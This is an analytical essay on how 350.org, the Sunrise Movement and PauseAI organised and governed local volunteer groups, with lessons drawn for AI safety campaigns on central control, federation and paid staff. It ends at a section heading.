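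Nearly 38% of those surveyed had heard about the day mainly through the internet, compared with under 5% at a large protest against the Republican convention in 2004. Fisher and Boekkooi (2010), in *Mobilizing friends and strangers*, found that people who heard through the internet or other media were much more likely to come alone than those who heard from people they knew. Someone who comes alone has no friend there to bring them to the next meeting, so online recruitment probably makes it harder to turn people who attend one event into lasting members, a process called absorption.

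### What the centre did and what the volunteers did

When the team went global, seven students took a continent each, and the one assigned Antarctica also took on the internet, McKibben recalls in *Climate Activism, Digital Technologies, and Organizational Change* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Hall, 2024). The team looked for people who worried about development, women's rights or peace, many of whom had never worked on climate. May Boeve, one of the founders, said in Bioneers' *A Conversation about Climate Activism with May Boeve, Executive Director of 350.org* that they also invited everyone listed in WiserEarth, an online directory of campaign groups.

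350.org's procedure changed little between its first day of action in 2009 and the one before the Paris climate summit, for which it published the organising guide *Global Climate March* (2015):

1. The centre chose a date shortly before a UN summit, and a theme. In 2009 the theme was the number 350, and in 2015 it was turning fossil fuels off and renewable energy on.
2. A volunteer registered an event by filling in an online form.
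3. The event got a web page where neighbours could sign up, and a place on a shared map.
4. The centre provided guides and training, and answered questions. In 2009 it broke the planning into nine steps and worked in more than 17 languages.
5. The volunteers held the event, photographed it and sent in their best pictures as soon as it was over.
6. Staff sorted the pictures, published them and offered them to journalists.

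McKibben compares this way of organising to a potluck supper, where the host sets the date and the guests bring the food. He told Work on Climate's *Expert Sessions* (2025) that 350.org let anybody use its logo, a risk he said an organisation like the World Wildlife Fund would never take with its panda logo. By his count, this had led to 20,000 demonstrations by 2025 without a single problem, though he acknowledged that trolling could change that.

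Local volunteers could start a group without permission, appoint themselves its leaders, write their own messages and choose their own tactics. One organiser in New Zealand, quoted in HuffPost's *350 Global Day of Action*, said the national committee gave her "total freedom" to design her event and offered help only if she wanted it.

Local groups controlled their own events but had no say over the campaign's date, theme or strategy. In 2015 a group could hold a march, a hike or a potluck, but 350.org wanted the photograph to convey the shared demand. 350.org also decided which photographs to promote, which gave it a lot of influence over whether anyone elsewhere heard about an event.

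### The day of action of October 2009

The first large test came on 24 October 2009, six weeks before the UN climate summit in Copenhagen, when volunteers held 5,245 events in 181 countries. Around the Dead Sea, Israelis formed a giant 3, Palestinians a 5 and Jordanians a 0, according to Democracy Now!'s *International Day of Climate Action Marked in 181 Nations* (2009).

About a dozen coordinators ran the day from a crowded office in New York. A HuffPost writer who spent the weekend with them thought individual conversations mattered more than the technology. The team answered every email, tweet and Facebook message, and spent much of their time on Skype. In some African and Asian cities, organisers had to sneak into five-star hotels to find an internet connection good enough to send their photographs.

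350.org received more than 19,000 photographs. The team showed them on billboards in Times Square, photographed the billboards and sent those pictures back to the people in them. McKibben wanted someone in Kenya or Peru to see herself 40 feet tall in New York and feel part of something large. Hestres's case study *350.org* treats such pictures as displays of strength, which show that a movement is worthy, united, numerous and committed.

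They also gave journalists a story that newspapers could not have covered on their own, since none can send reporters to 5,000 places. Jamie Henn, one of the coordinators, sent pictures to news desks and put reporters in touch with local organisers. HuffPost's writer thought most of CNN's coverage was good but amounted to a guided tour of 350.org's home page.

Hall and other scholars quote CNN's description of the day as "the most widespread day of political action in our planet's history". Democracy Now! attributed almost the same claim to 350.org, so CNN may well have got it from the organisers. The claim may still be true, but CNN's description is weak evidence for it.

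The Copenhagen summit ended without the binding agreement campaigners wanted. Hall points out that most governments settle their positions long before a summit. The day mainly showed that a tiny organisation could find thousands of willing people, and it left the organisation with their contact details.

### What the ratios hide

With a dozen coordinators for 5,245 events, each had about 437. Spending one hour on each event would have taken a coordinator 11 weeks of full-time work. An hour is enough for a few emails and a call, so the volunteers must have done nearly all the planning.

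The ratio also leaves out unpaid people who worked between the central staff and the local organisers. In New Zealand, for example, a committee with an office in Wellington ran a banner-making workshop. Environmental organisations in many countries joined in too, presumably with their own staff, whom the ratio doesn't count.

By July 2015, 350.org had more than 4,000 groups and fewer than 100 staff, according to a Mashable article that SEARCA reposted as *The social strategy that is super sizing the climate movement*. That is more than 40 groups per employee. This ratio isn't comparable with the 2009 figure, which counts events lasting an afternoon rather than groups meant to last for years.

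350.org's later days of action had far fewer events per staff member than in 2009, when there were 437 per coordinator. In February 2015, a day of action on divestment had 450 events, or about five for each member of staff. In September 2018, Rise for Climate had over 820 actions in 91 countries, in the year that 350.org expected to have more than 60 staff with digital duties, according to Ali, in *Be digital critical, listen first and other lessons from 350.org's digital transformation*. That is about 14 actions for each of those employees. The staff were probably working just as hard, but by then they were working on long campaigns as well as days of action, so events per employee had become a poor measure of their work.

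A count of events also doesn't measure their size. It gives the same weight to a 2009 event in Addis Ababa with more than 15,000 schoolchildren as to one photographed in Iraq that consisted of a single woman standing in the Ishtar Gate (Climate Action Network's *International Day of Climate Action rocks the world*, 2009).

In a message 350.org posted in *Where we stand Friday Oct 30*, Ban Ki-moon thanked "millions of people" for taking part. Even two million would have required an average of 381 people per event. If the events had averaged the same size as the ten that Fisher studied in 2007, the total would have been about 440,000. Those ten were all American and may have been unusual, but "millions" still looks like a guess.

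The counts also don't show how long a group lasted. Two days before the 2009 events, *Get Ready to Join 350* (Rowell, 2009) reported that 350.org had nearly 200,000 activists in "dozens" of grassroots groups, so established 350.org groups can't have organised most of the 5,245 events. A few years after the count of 4,000, Boeve spoke of "hundreds" of affiliates and close partners. The larger number probably included web pages that people had set up for a single march, so the difference doesn't mean that nine in ten groups had closed. 350.org does not seem to have published the number of groups that met regularly.

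One alternative to such "vanity metrics", which Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Hall describe, is to count the members who come back for another action. 350.org could similarly have counted the towns that held events in both 2009 and 2010.

### Keystone XL

Volunteers give an afternoon to a day of action, but the fight over the Keystone XL pipeline went on for a decade after 350.org joined it in 2011. The pipeline was planned to carry oil from the tar sands of Alberta towards refineries on the Gulf of Mexico.

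The organisation began with a centralised protest, asking people to come to Washington and risk arrest. Police arrested more than 1,200 of them at sit-ins outside the White House that August and September. Hestres found in his dissertation, *Internet-Mediated Climate Change Advocacy*, that climate groups put more emphasis on difficult offline actions like these, while older environmental organisations put more on easy online ones, particularly donations.

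350.org then used its local supporters to keep up the pressure. When President Obama travelled, the organiser Sara Shor and her colleagues emailed people along his route and encouraged them to plan their own protests to meet him. Mashable credits 350.org with prompting 750 protests against the pipeline. Shor said this had shown the president a movement "in every town and in every state". She exaggerated, since the United States has about 19,000 incorporated towns and cities, but it may still have seemed that way to Obama if he met a protest at every stop.

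Obama refused the permit in November 2015. President Trump revived the project in 2017, President Biden cancelled its permit on his first day in office in January 2021, and the company gave up that June. The campaigners did not stop the southern section, from Oklahoma to Texas, which began carrying oil in 2014.

350.org can claim only part of this victory. Indigenous nations and Nebraska ranchers were fighting the pipeline before 350.org got involved, and *Mark Hertsgaard*, civilresistance.info's summary of an article by that journalist, describes 350.org as supporting an Indigenous struggle. The landowners refused to sell access to their land and challenged the route in court. Their case led the State Department to suspend its review in April 2014. By the time Obama decided, the price of oil had roughly halved, which weakened the case for the pipeline. In 2018 a federal judge halted construction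 in a lawsuit by the Indigenous Environmental Network and others.

On the other hand, Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State, had said in 2010 that her department was inclined to approve the pipeline. Landowners could delay it, but they had little reason to make it a test of the president's record on climate, and people in Ohio had little reason to care about a route through Nebraska until 350.org gave them one. When Obama refused the permit, he said that approving it would have undercut America's leadership on climate change. 350.org probably did a lot to make him see the decision that way. The landowners and Indigenous nations gave it time to do so by delaying the pipeline.

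### Fossil fuel divestment

The divestment campaign required more work from local groups. Each had to persuade a university, church, city or pension fund to sell its shares in fossil fuel companies. Group members had to find out what the institution owned, gather support, meet the trustees and try again if they refused. Student groups also had to replace leaders who graduated.

Students at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania were already campaigning for divestment when McKibben made the national case for it in *Rolling Stone* in July 2012. 350.org spread his article through its email list and social networks, and the article received more than 140,000 Facebook likes. McKibben then toured the country to recruit campaigners. For the day of action in February 2015, Louise Hazan, who worked on the European campaign, wrote the emails and prepared the toolkits for local groups.

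Divestment suited distributed organising better than the Keystone XL pipeline campaign did. The pipeline's permit depended on the president's decision, but a group at a small college could win there even if every other group lost. Swarthmore's board refused to divest in 2015, but by 2021 campaigners had counted nearly 1,500 institutions, with combined assets of about $39 trillion, that had made some commitment to divest. The shares they sold or promised to sell were a small fraction of those assets.

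Boeve's best example was Ireland, the first country to commit to divesting. Most of the credit belongs to people there, including Thomas Pringle, the independent member of parliament who introduced the divestment bill, and the Catholic charity Trócaire, which campaigned for it.

Selling shares does not by itself close a coal mine, because somebody else buys them. Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury of the University of Oxford concluded in *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign* (2013) that the direct financial effect would probably be small and that the stigma could matter more. McKibben would mostly agree. He told Work on Climate that the larger aim of any such fight is to change people's sense of what is normal, and that this is hard to explain to funders who want results they can count. Progress towards that aim is also hard to check, so campaigners can always claim to be making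 it.

Even so, the divestment groups had a clear advantage over the volunteers of 2009, because a group that had not yet won knew what to do next.

### Groups that went quiet

Before the People's Climate March, 350.org offered anyone a "hub", a web page they could adapt for their own group. Skaters against climate change, for example, set one up. 350.org had promised that the march was about more than a single day, but Liacas reports that many hubs went idle afterwards, which he blames on a lack of staff to support them. David Karpf suggested to Mashable that the difficulty was finding work for the groups: "What we are going to give all these groups to do?"

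Both explanations are plausible, and they call for different remedies. More staff would help a group that has a plan but no skills, and would do less for a group of skaters who wanted to join one march and have done so.

Hollaback!, a campaign against street harassment, at first gave its volunteers only an online guide. They started 20 local sites between 2005 and 2010, and only three stayed active. From 2011 it required new leaders to take three months of online classes on running a campaign and speaking to the press. It went on to train more than 300 leaders in 26 countries, and found that its groups were more active and stable. Liacas gives no survival rate for the later groups, and a compulsory course also puts off people who would have left anyway, so the classes may not explain all of the improvement.

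Karpf had seen a more durable version in Democracy for America, which grew out of Howard Dean's failed 2004 presidential campaign. Dean's supporters had used the website Meetup to form local groups. Karpf recalls that the campaign left behind groups in many towns and a list of 3.5 million supporters. He thought this model had more long-term potential than the other online ones he studied. Dean's volunteers had presumably met often enough to have their own reasons to continue, unlike people who had gathered once for a photograph.

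The quality of events also varied, because 350.org's open invitation brought in both experienced campaigners and complete beginners, and its central staff could not check thousands of events in advance. McKibben sees the small events as good practice for beginners, and a dull rally in one town does little harm to the rest. A poor meeting with a university's trustees does more harm, because the group may not get another for a year.

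Local groups also depended on the centre for money and attention. 350.org paid for about 400 young leaders to attend several days of training in Turkey, which few of them could have afforded. Local groups also relied on its press contacts and map. Social media did not remove this dependence. An organiser with Fridays for Future in Uganda, cited by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Hall, complained that platforms showed African posts to fewer people than European ones. 350.org also depended on the platforms. In 2016 Facebook began favouring posts from friends and family over those from organisations, and by 2018 350.org was reaching fewer people online and had to rebuild its digital systems.

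McKibben worries that staff begin to see themselves as the organisation. He thinks the danger is greatest between campaigns, when people at the centre discuss strategy, which is harder to share among volunteers than a day of action.

### Which of these conditions AI groups have

350.org started at a good moment. McKibben describes an "unfilled ecological niche", because nobody had yet built a global grassroots movement on climate and people everywhere were eager for something to do. The rush to join PauseAI UK in September 2026 suggests that some people now feel the same about AI. But 350.org found volunteers in 181 countries, and nobody has shown that concern about advanced AI is spread that widely.

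350.org could also plan around the Copenhagen climate summit. Campaigners knew the date well in advance and expected governments to decide something there. Governments have held a series of AI summits since 2023, and PauseAI volunteers in about a dozen countries protested before the one in Seoul in May 2024. The next is due in Switzerland in 2027. These summits do not negotiate binding treaties, so they give people less reason to turn out, but they would still let local groups plan months ahead.

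The number 350 needed no translation, and people could spell it out with their bodies on a beach. It was a proposed safe limit for carbon dioxide in parts per million, so anyone could compare it with the measured level, which had already reached 387 in 2009. AI campaigners have nothing like it. Nobody can check the 10% chance of extinction that newspapers reported in September against a measurement. "Pause" is short enough for a banner, but campaign groups have different demands. Irreplaceable wants a freeze, StopAI wants a permanent ban and Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies.

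After the first event, local groups could visit their elected representative or, on the terms discussed earlier, work with residents who oppose a data centre. Students could also ask their university not to hold shares in Anthropic, which began trading in November. Other investors would quickly buy any shares a university sold, so the campaign's effect would have to come mostly from stigma, as it did with oil.

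Software can now do some of the central team's work in minutes, such as translating a guide into 17 languages or sorting 19,000 photographs. Automating the replies to volunteers would be a mistake, though, because the coordinators of 2009 thought personal attention kept people involved. Photographs are weaker evidence than they were in 2009, because anyone can now generate a convincing picture of a rally that never happened. A newspaper would have good reason to doubt thousands of images from strangers, so an AI safety group might need a local reporter or a partner organisation to vouch for each event.

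The closest AI equivalent so far is Irreplaceable's walkout in October 2026, which took place at 50 American cities and campuses. Step It Up is a fairer comparison than 350.org's global day, because it was also a new American campaign in its first year. Step It Up's weaker day of action, in November 2007, had nearly ten times as many events as the walkout.

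## Local freedom and central control

350.org let anyone use its logo, and McKibben says nobody has abused it. Few campaigns are this permissive. A new local group soon has to decide whom to march with, what to tell a reporter and whether to block a road, and its choices affect every other group with the same name.

If the centre makes these decisions, growth slows. If 300 groups each need one decision a week, and each decision takes half an hour, the centre has 150 hours of work a week, or about four full-time jobs. The groups would wait longest in the weeks when a big news story made people want to act. If the local groups decide, they can act the same evening, but their message and conduct may drift from the campaign's. One group might take up an extra cause, another might quarrel with an ally, and journalists might treat both as the policy of the whole campaign.

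### Front-loading

Front-loading is meant to resolve this dilemma by making the central decisions early. A small founding team fixes the campaign's story, strategy and rules before it recruits anyone, then teaches them to every newcomer. New groups can act without asking permission because they already know the campaign's goals and what it will not do. *Building Structure Shapes* (Brazzell, 2021), a study of six American campaign organisations, lists structure, strategy, story and culture as the things founders fix. Organisers call these together the movement's "DNA".

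The Ecologist's *Movement power* compares a front-loaded campaign to an animal that is born with certain instincts but can still learn new behaviour. The founders are responsible for keeping the campaign's DNA intact, but they rely largely on their prestige to persuade recruits, so a local group that ignores them may face no penalty beyond their disapproval.

The founders of an AI group could, for example, decide at the start that it will only ask for an international pause. A volunteer in Leeds would then know what to say if a radio presenter asked whether Britain should pause on its own. But founders can't foresee every question, and the same volunteer might not know how to respond if the government offered to ban one dangerous kind of training and leave the rest alone.

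### How Sunrise grew

The Sunrise Movement was the biggest trial of front-loading in the American climate movement. Twelve young people who had campaigned against pipelines and for divestment began a year of planning in early 2016, according to *Understanding Sunrise, Part 1* by William Lawrence (2022), who was one of the twelve.

They had all trained with Momentum, an American institute that began in 2014 and taught activists to combine mass protest with the methods of unions and community organisations. Mass protest can draw in thousands of people within days but often collapses within six months. Unions and community organisations grow slowly, but they train leaders and last longer. Momentum taught a cycle in which a dramatic action attracts attention, organisers recruit the people who respond, and a mass training prepares them to hold the next action. Jaye and Lawrence (2022), in *Understanding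 Sunrise, Part 2*, complain that the course taught little about how to do the slower organising. They think that in practice Sunrise combined protest with election campaigning.

Momentum also argued that groups trained in the same DNA could multiply without central coordination. The founders didn't quite believe this. They wanted a national office to train people, start new groups, raise money and adjust the strategy, and "naturally, it would be run by us".

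Any three people who accepted the Sunrise Movement's principles could call themselves part of the movement. Sunrise offered new local groups, called hubs, six weeks of coaching. The Intercept (2020) reported that the hubs were legally separate from the national organisation, which encouraged them to make their own election endorsements.

Sunrise started slowly. In 2018 more than 70 young people moved into eight shared houses in five swing states, where they lived on small stipends, registered voters and confronted politicians about money from fossil fuel companies. On 13 November, a week after the midterm elections, 200 activists, most of them from those houses, sat in at the office of Nancy Pelosi, who was about to become Speaker of the House. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a newly elected congresswoman, joined them, and the Green New Deal became national news.

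Supporters held more than 100 local actions the following week, and 1,500 people came to Washington for more sit-ins in December. Jaye and Lawrence recall that Sunrise had no more than about 20 hubs before November. By spring it had hundreds. Front-loading helped make this possible, because Sunrise had a plan and a training course ready when new supporters arrived.

In 2021 Brazzell counted 336 Sunrise hubs, 233,000 email subscribers and nearly 7,000 members who had recently taken part in more demanding actions. That is about 21 active people per hub, within the range of 5 to 30 active members that Sunrise gives.

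### What the hubs could not decide

A hub could refuse to join a national campaign, which Sunrise called voting with your feet, but it had no say in what the campaign would be. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organisation that disappoints you and staying to argue for change, and Sunrise made the first easier for hubs than the second.

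Lawrence and Jaye, in *Understanding Sunrise*, the third essay in their series, call the standard account that Sunrise's trainers gave new members "a lie of omission". When a volunteer asked how Sunrise made decisions, the trainer would say that hubs were fully autonomous, but would not mention the steering committee of about ten people, seven of them founders, who directed the national campaigns, press work, fundraising and political action committees. The founders rarely talked about this hierarchy because they worried that left-wing activists would object to it.

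In August 2019 the leaders considered a wave of local campaigns but decided to concentrate on Washington. By late that year, some hubs were tired of pressuring the same member of Congress and wanted to campaign for a Green New Deal in their own cities. Lawrence admits that the national team sometimes controlled hubs' messages too tightly. Hubs struggled to fit the national story, which sounded focus-grouped, to their own towns, and members of colour felt that the mostly white staff gave them too little help.

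The plan failed in early 2020. Sunrise had expected to build on Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign and then hold the largest youth strike yet after the election, but Sanders lost and the pandemic stopped people from gathering. The founders had deliberately kept the Green New Deal vague so that many groups could support it, and this had also hidden disagreements inside Sunrise. Sunrise now had to choose a new strategy. Front-loading had spared members such decisions for three years, so they had no accepted way to make one.

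Meanwhile, Sunrise's central organisation grew from about a dozen salaried staff in 2018 to more than 50 in 2019 and more than 100 in 2020. The staff formed a union, which management recognised in December 2020. Lawrence and Jaye think that negotiations between managers and staff then took up the organisation's attention, and that volunteers became less prominent.

### The conflict of 2021

Sunrise had a National Hub Council of fifteen volunteers who were supposed to comment on the staff's proposals. Lake Liao, who had founded a hub in his Michigan school district, describes how it worked in The Princeton Progressive's *What Went Wrong with the Sunrise Movement?*. He joined the council at fifteen because a staff member recommended him. When staff proposed a support programme for 50 of the stronger hubs, the council objected that a movement claiming 500 hubs should not help only a tenth of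 them. The staff went ahead with the plan unchanged.

In spring 2021 a group of volunteers set up the Movement Democracy Project to demand more openness and a share in national decisions. They used Sunrise's online channels to question staff about how the organisation hired people, chose the Hub Council and decided its position on President Biden. Senior staff agreed to hold calls with them, but some volunteers used the calls to attack individuals, which convinced many staff that the project was acting in bad faith. Several hubs secretly discussed leaving Sunrise, and the staff soon found out.

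Sunrise had other disputes that year. In June its creative director said that it had fired him for circulating demands from its Black Caucus, Fox News reported. In October the Washington hub pulled out of speaking at a voting rights rally because three Jewish organisations with ties to Israel were taking part, and asked the organisers to remove the three groups. The Forward's *Sunrise Movement distances itself from boycott of Zionist groups* (2021) reports that the national organisation said it had not seen the hub's statement, and that hubs were run by volunteers and could act independently. It distanced itself from the hub without condemning it. One of the three Jewish organisations called this response shameful, and Sunrise's hub at George Washington University publicly condemned the Washington hub.

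Loose control usually goes wrong in this way. The hub's statement was not about climate policy, so the front-loaded strategy gave no guidance on it. Outsiders blamed the national organisation for a statement it had not approved and, by its own account, had no right to prevent.

### Why Sunrise shrank

Members approved new bylaws in July 2022, with about 700 votes cast. The bylaws called for volunteers to elect a team of twelve to govern Sunrise alongside the staff. Seventeen months later, The Princeton Progressive reported that the election had still not happened. Liao estimated that the number of hubs had fallen from over 500 in 2021 to about 100, a drop of 80%, or closer to 70% if measured from Brazzell's count of 336.

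Liao thinks the refusal to share power drove out many of Sunrise's most skilled volunteers. They had learned to plan campaigns, but staff told them that trained professionals knew better. He rejects the excuse that students graduate and leave, pointing out that his school's hub survived because he spent three years training a younger student to replace him. Liao lost these arguments, which may colour his account, but Lawrence and Jaye, who were on the other side, largely agree with him. They write that the leaders set up committees to absorb criticism and turned down every proposal that would have reduced their authority.

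The founders did this because they thought handing power to members would cause chaos just when Congress might pass a climate law. Congress did pass one, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022. The founders call it Sunrise's biggest legislative victory, and consider the decline in Sunrise's ranks its biggest loss. That loss mattered more later, when President Trump began dismantling the law's programmes and Sunrise had far fewer hubs to defend them.

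A lack of democracy can't explain the whole decline. The pandemic and Biden's victory reduced street protest across the American left. The Democratic Socialists of America, whose elections Liao admires, also lost many members under Biden, though Sunrise lost a larger share of its hubs. Lawrence and Jaye also blame their failure to build strong local campaigns in 2019, when recruits were plentiful.

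Brazzell also notes that some hubs needed more help from staff before they could take part in national campaigns, while others wanted staff to leave them alone. A single rule on autonomy was bound to disappoint one group. Sunrise responded with regional organisers and a network through which hubs coached each other.

### Sunrise since 2022

Sunrise brought in outside help to redesign its structure, including volunteers' role in national decisions, according to Leading Change Network's *Lessons, explorations, and challenges in structure from the Sunrise Movement* (2022). It later sorted its hubs into three types, which Sunrise's *FIND your home in the movement* describes. "Chapters" have at least 30 active members and commit to multi-year local campaigns, and there are also smaller community hubs and student hubs. This treats strong and weak groups somewhat differently. Sunrise's undated *Frequently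 asked questions* says that the organisation is still "building internal democratic systems".

Sunrise has used those systems to make at least one large decision. On 5 September 2025, 74% of delegates from more than 100 hubs voted to widen its mission to include fighting authoritarianism, according to The Intercept's *Sunrise Movement, Founded to Fight Climate Change, Pivots to Fighting Trump* (2025). Its executive director, Aru Shiney-Ajay, said Sunrise still aimed to win federal climate legislation, which she thought impossible under an authoritarian government.

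By November 2026, only one of Sunrise's four listed campaigns was directly about climate. Fisher (2026), in *What's Next for the Climate Movement?*, takes this as a sign that the movement is in "abeyance", meaning it is keeping itself alive until politics becomes more favourable. Sunrise can still get attention. On 12 November its members occupied the office of Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. Lawrence, who had resigned from Sunrise's leadership in 2021, won a seat in Congress that month, according to WJR's *From Organizer to Congressman* (2026). Sunrise celebrated his victory by calling for green jobs instead of "billionaire data centers".

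The 2025 vote should worry an AI group with a single demand. The members changed course together, through a proper procedure, whereas drift usually involves a few local groups acting on their own. A group that gives its members real power has to accept that they may use it to change the group's direction.

### PauseAI's federation

PauseAI has chosen tighter control than Sunrise did. It is a federation, a set of groups bound by shared founding documents and otherwise free to run their own work. By June 2026 it had more than fifteen national groups, which it calls chapters. Da Rui and Fournes set out the arrangement:

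- **Charter and founding documents:** Every chapter adopts the same mission, values, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. It may add to them but not contradict them.
- **Membership:** Every member signs the code of conduct.
- **Name:** Chapters use the PauseAI name under a brand licence, which the global organisation can revoke.
- **Tools:** The global organisation is taking ownership of the web domains, social media channels and software that chapters use, so that it can withdraw them. It had not finished doing this by June.
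- **Press:** Local groups pass regional media requests to their national team. National teams pass important requests to the global communications director.

Chapters decide almost everything else. PauseAI uses front-loading, as Sunrise did, but it can also enforce it by taking the PauseAI name away from a chapter that strays. Sunrise's founders could only argue with a hub that did so.

The tools may prove more useful than the licence, because PauseAI can withdraw them one at a time. Revoking a licence ends the relationship, so the centre would probably hesitate to do it over one bad interview. It could instead suspend the chapter's access to a mailing tool for a month. But central ownership also makes chapters more vulnerable to trouble at the centre. One reader of the fundraising post asked what would happen to local projects if the global organisation ran out of money. If it owned the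 chapters' domains and shut down, they could lose their websites.

Sending press requests upwards keeps the message consistent but could cause delays in a crisis. A local paper that wants a quote by four o'clock will ring somebody else if the answer has to come from another country. The British branch, which has its own spokesman, probably had little trouble in September 2026, but a new chapter with no press officer would find the rule harder to work with.

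PauseAI used to have a leadership team of about twenty people, with different members attending each meeting. It has replaced that team with a small paid executive team and an advisory council where senior volunteers and chapter leaders can give their views. The council resembles Sunrise's Hub Council, whose advice could also be ignored. PauseAI is more open than Sunrise because it publishes its structure, so volunteers know who is in charge when they join, though they may still resent the arrangement after three years of unpaid work.

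A good argument against giving members full control is that they could change the group's purpose. PauseAI Australia's director thought that half of new members cared more about other AI issues than about extinction, and could easily lose a vote on the question. A reasonable compromise would be to let chapters elect part of the board and choose the joint campaigns, but not let an ordinary vote change the mission or the ban on violence. This would slow some decisions, but it would give PauseAI an accepted way to choose a new strategy if it suddenly needed one, as Sunrise did in 2020.

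### What the federation has done so far

PauseAI's main shared tool is Activoice, which lets a supporter send a personalised email to a politician in under a minute. The centre provides the software, but each chapter keeps its own list of politicians to contact, so people who know the country choose the targets. PauseAI says it also got its first real participation figures from Activoice.

Twelve chapters took part in the first coordinated campaign, before the AI summit in India in February 2026. PauseAI reports thousands of petition signatures and thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. It gives no exact totals, but even 10,000 emails would average only about 700 per country. It also does not say whether any politician replied or changed position.

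The second campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", uses worries about employment to start conversations about extinction. PauseAI gives the most detail for France, where the chapter held demonstrations in three cities at once, recruited six partner organisations, collected more than 70 testimonies and prompted an estimated 1,000 or more emails. *Le Monde* covered its survey. Outsiders can check the press coverage and probably the demonstrations, but only PauseAI can count the emails. The French chapter is also PauseAI's strongest, so its results are weak evidence of what happened elsewhere.

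Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that the best-known achievements of early 2026 cannot be credited to the new structure. Chapters carried out the London march and the Brussels conference, and had largely planned them before the federation existed. These events are evidence that PauseAI has capable national groups, but not that a charter or a licence made those groups better.

Some of the useful ideas have also come from the chapters. The French chapter turned its campaign around the G7 summit into a kit that others could copy. The British chapter built a platform on which volunteers claim tasks, and PauseAI was considering adopting it everywhere. A federation has an advantage over a single national office because it can try something in one country before imposing it on fifteen.

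The number of chapters is hard to interpret because a "national group" could be a hundred paying members, as in France, or a few people with a chat server. PauseAI reports about 200 volunteer applications a month worldwide, and says that newcomers were already arriving faster than it could take them in. That September, the British branch alone received tens of thousands of sign-ups within days. At 200 a month, 20,000 applications would take more than eight years to arrive. Signing up is a smaller commitment than applying to volunteer, but the federation had clearly not prepared for a rush of that size.

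### PauseAI and PauseAI US

PauseAI US, the most important American group to use the PauseAI name, is outside the federation. Da Rui and Fournes mentioned it only once in their fundraising post, to say that the post was not about it.

One of the readers who objected argued that nobody could properly assess PauseAI without understanding what the American group had done, and that a history that omitted how the two groups had developed together was not candid. He urged PauseAI to disclose more while it was asking for money. A staff member replied that the relationship was not central to an already long overview, that PauseAI wanted to be accurate about a separate organisation, and that it would say more later. The reader thought this reply sounded like customer service.

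He had a point. Donors were being asked to trust a design meant to hold groups in many countries together, so it was relevant that two organisations had nearly the same name, and that one of them was in the country where most of the leading AI companies are based. PauseAI's staff acknowledged that people already found the names confusing. But a fundraising post is a poor place for one organisation to give its version of another's history, and a short joint statement would be fairer.

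A revocable licence could have helped only if PauseAI US had signed one early, when it was still small and depended on the global group. PauseAI wrote its federation charter after December 2025, when the American organisation was already independent. Once a group has its own staff, donors and reputation, taking away its name would mean a public fight and perhaps a lawsuit. PauseAI might not win, since courts are often reluctant to grant exclusive rights to words that only describe a group's goal.

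Even a signed licence would not have resolved the reader's complaint, which was about disclosure. The same problem could recur with PauseAI France, which has its own paying members and payroll. The more successful a chapter is, the less losing its licence would hurt it, so PauseAI will need its strongest chapters to want to stay.

### The StopAI incident

StopAI expelled a founder in November 2025. According to the group, he had assaulted a colleague who refused to give him access to its money, and had made statements rejecting non-violence. Members feared he might get a weapon and attack AI company employees, so they also warned the police.

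Other AI groups had reason to worry even though they were not involved. Newspaper readers may not know the difference between StopAI and PauseAI, and opponents have no reason to explain it. Da Rui and Fournes list association with violence among the things that could destroy their movement, and think the damage can be reversed only if PauseAI reacts quickly. Their policy is to dissociate publicly from anyone who advocates violence.

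A licence would have made no difference here, because StopAI did not use PauseAI's name. PauseAI's rule against breaking the law had already kept the two organisations separate, but it could not ensure that the public knew this. StopAI also expelled its founder, as PauseAI would expel a chapter. That made clear that he no longer spoke for the group, but it could not make him less dangerous if the fears about him were right. Expulsion may even increase the risk, because it cuts an angry person off from the people best placed to notice what he is planning.

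It seems to have helped that colleagues kept him away from the money, took his words seriously and called the police, even though this was bound to bring their group terrible publicity. Any AI group could prepare for the same situation by requiring two people to approve payments, deciding in advance who will contact the police, and letting members report a threat without first having to convince a friend of the person who made it. It could also agree with the other groups to warn each other. These precautions would help with members and people the group already knows, but much less with a stranger like the suspect in the petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's home, whose known link to PauseAI was its public chat server. There, the group mostly has to rely on its moderators.

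## Paid staff and volunteer leaders over several years

An AI safety group can either pay staff to do jobs such as moderating a chat server or leave those jobs to volunteers. The choice matters more over several years than in any one week. A group that relies on volunteers may lose its best people before the public starts to listen, while one that hires staff may be unable to pay them once the public loses interest.

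Many climate groups built up slowly, hired quickly at the peak and cut jobs when money and support fell away. Some later began to rebuild. AI groups are at an earlier stage, but they already experienced something like a peak when public interest in AI risk surged in 2026. During that surge, Fournes, in *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, asked readers to spend a few days doing nothing but contacting journalists and politicians, joining or organising protests, and speaking out in public. He advised them to contact journalists and politicians through existing organisations, which were "capacity constrained".

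### What staff and volunteers each supply

Paid staff give a campaign continuity. An employee who negotiates a march route with the police in April will probably still be there in September and remember what both sides agreed. Staff can also act quickly because they are at work on weekdays, when reporters ring and officials hold meetings. And a group can hire someone with a specialist skill, such as accountancy, that few members want to practise in their spare time. But salaries are a fixed cost, the same in a quiet month as in a busy one.

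Volunteers extend a campaign's reach. PauseAI could never afford an employee in every town, but a volunteer who already lives there knows the local paper and the people who run the church hall. Volunteers also have more legitimacy with politicians. The congressman in Pittsburgh wanted to hear from his constituents, and a paid campaigner from another state is not one of them. Some volunteers also bring money and ideas. *One year of PauseAI UK* credits the volunteer Didier Coeurnelle with initiating and funding the February 2026 Brussels conference.

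The drawback of relying on volunteers is that they leave. PauseAI says that some of its early groups ended because one or two main volunteers got busy or moved away. Ten volunteers who each give four hours a week supply as many hours as one full-time employee, but somebody has to brief ten people instead of one and replace each volunteer who leaves.

Campaign groups differ in who makes decisions as well as in who does the work. In a staff-directed group, paid employees set the plan and volunteers carry it out, while in a volunteer-led group, unpaid members choose the plan and hold the main offices. A volunteer-led group can still employ people, as the Sierra Club does under a board that its members elect. Sunrise had plenty of volunteers but was mostly staff-directed, and it lost many of its hubs after quarrelling over who should make decisions.

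### Why some local groups keep people active

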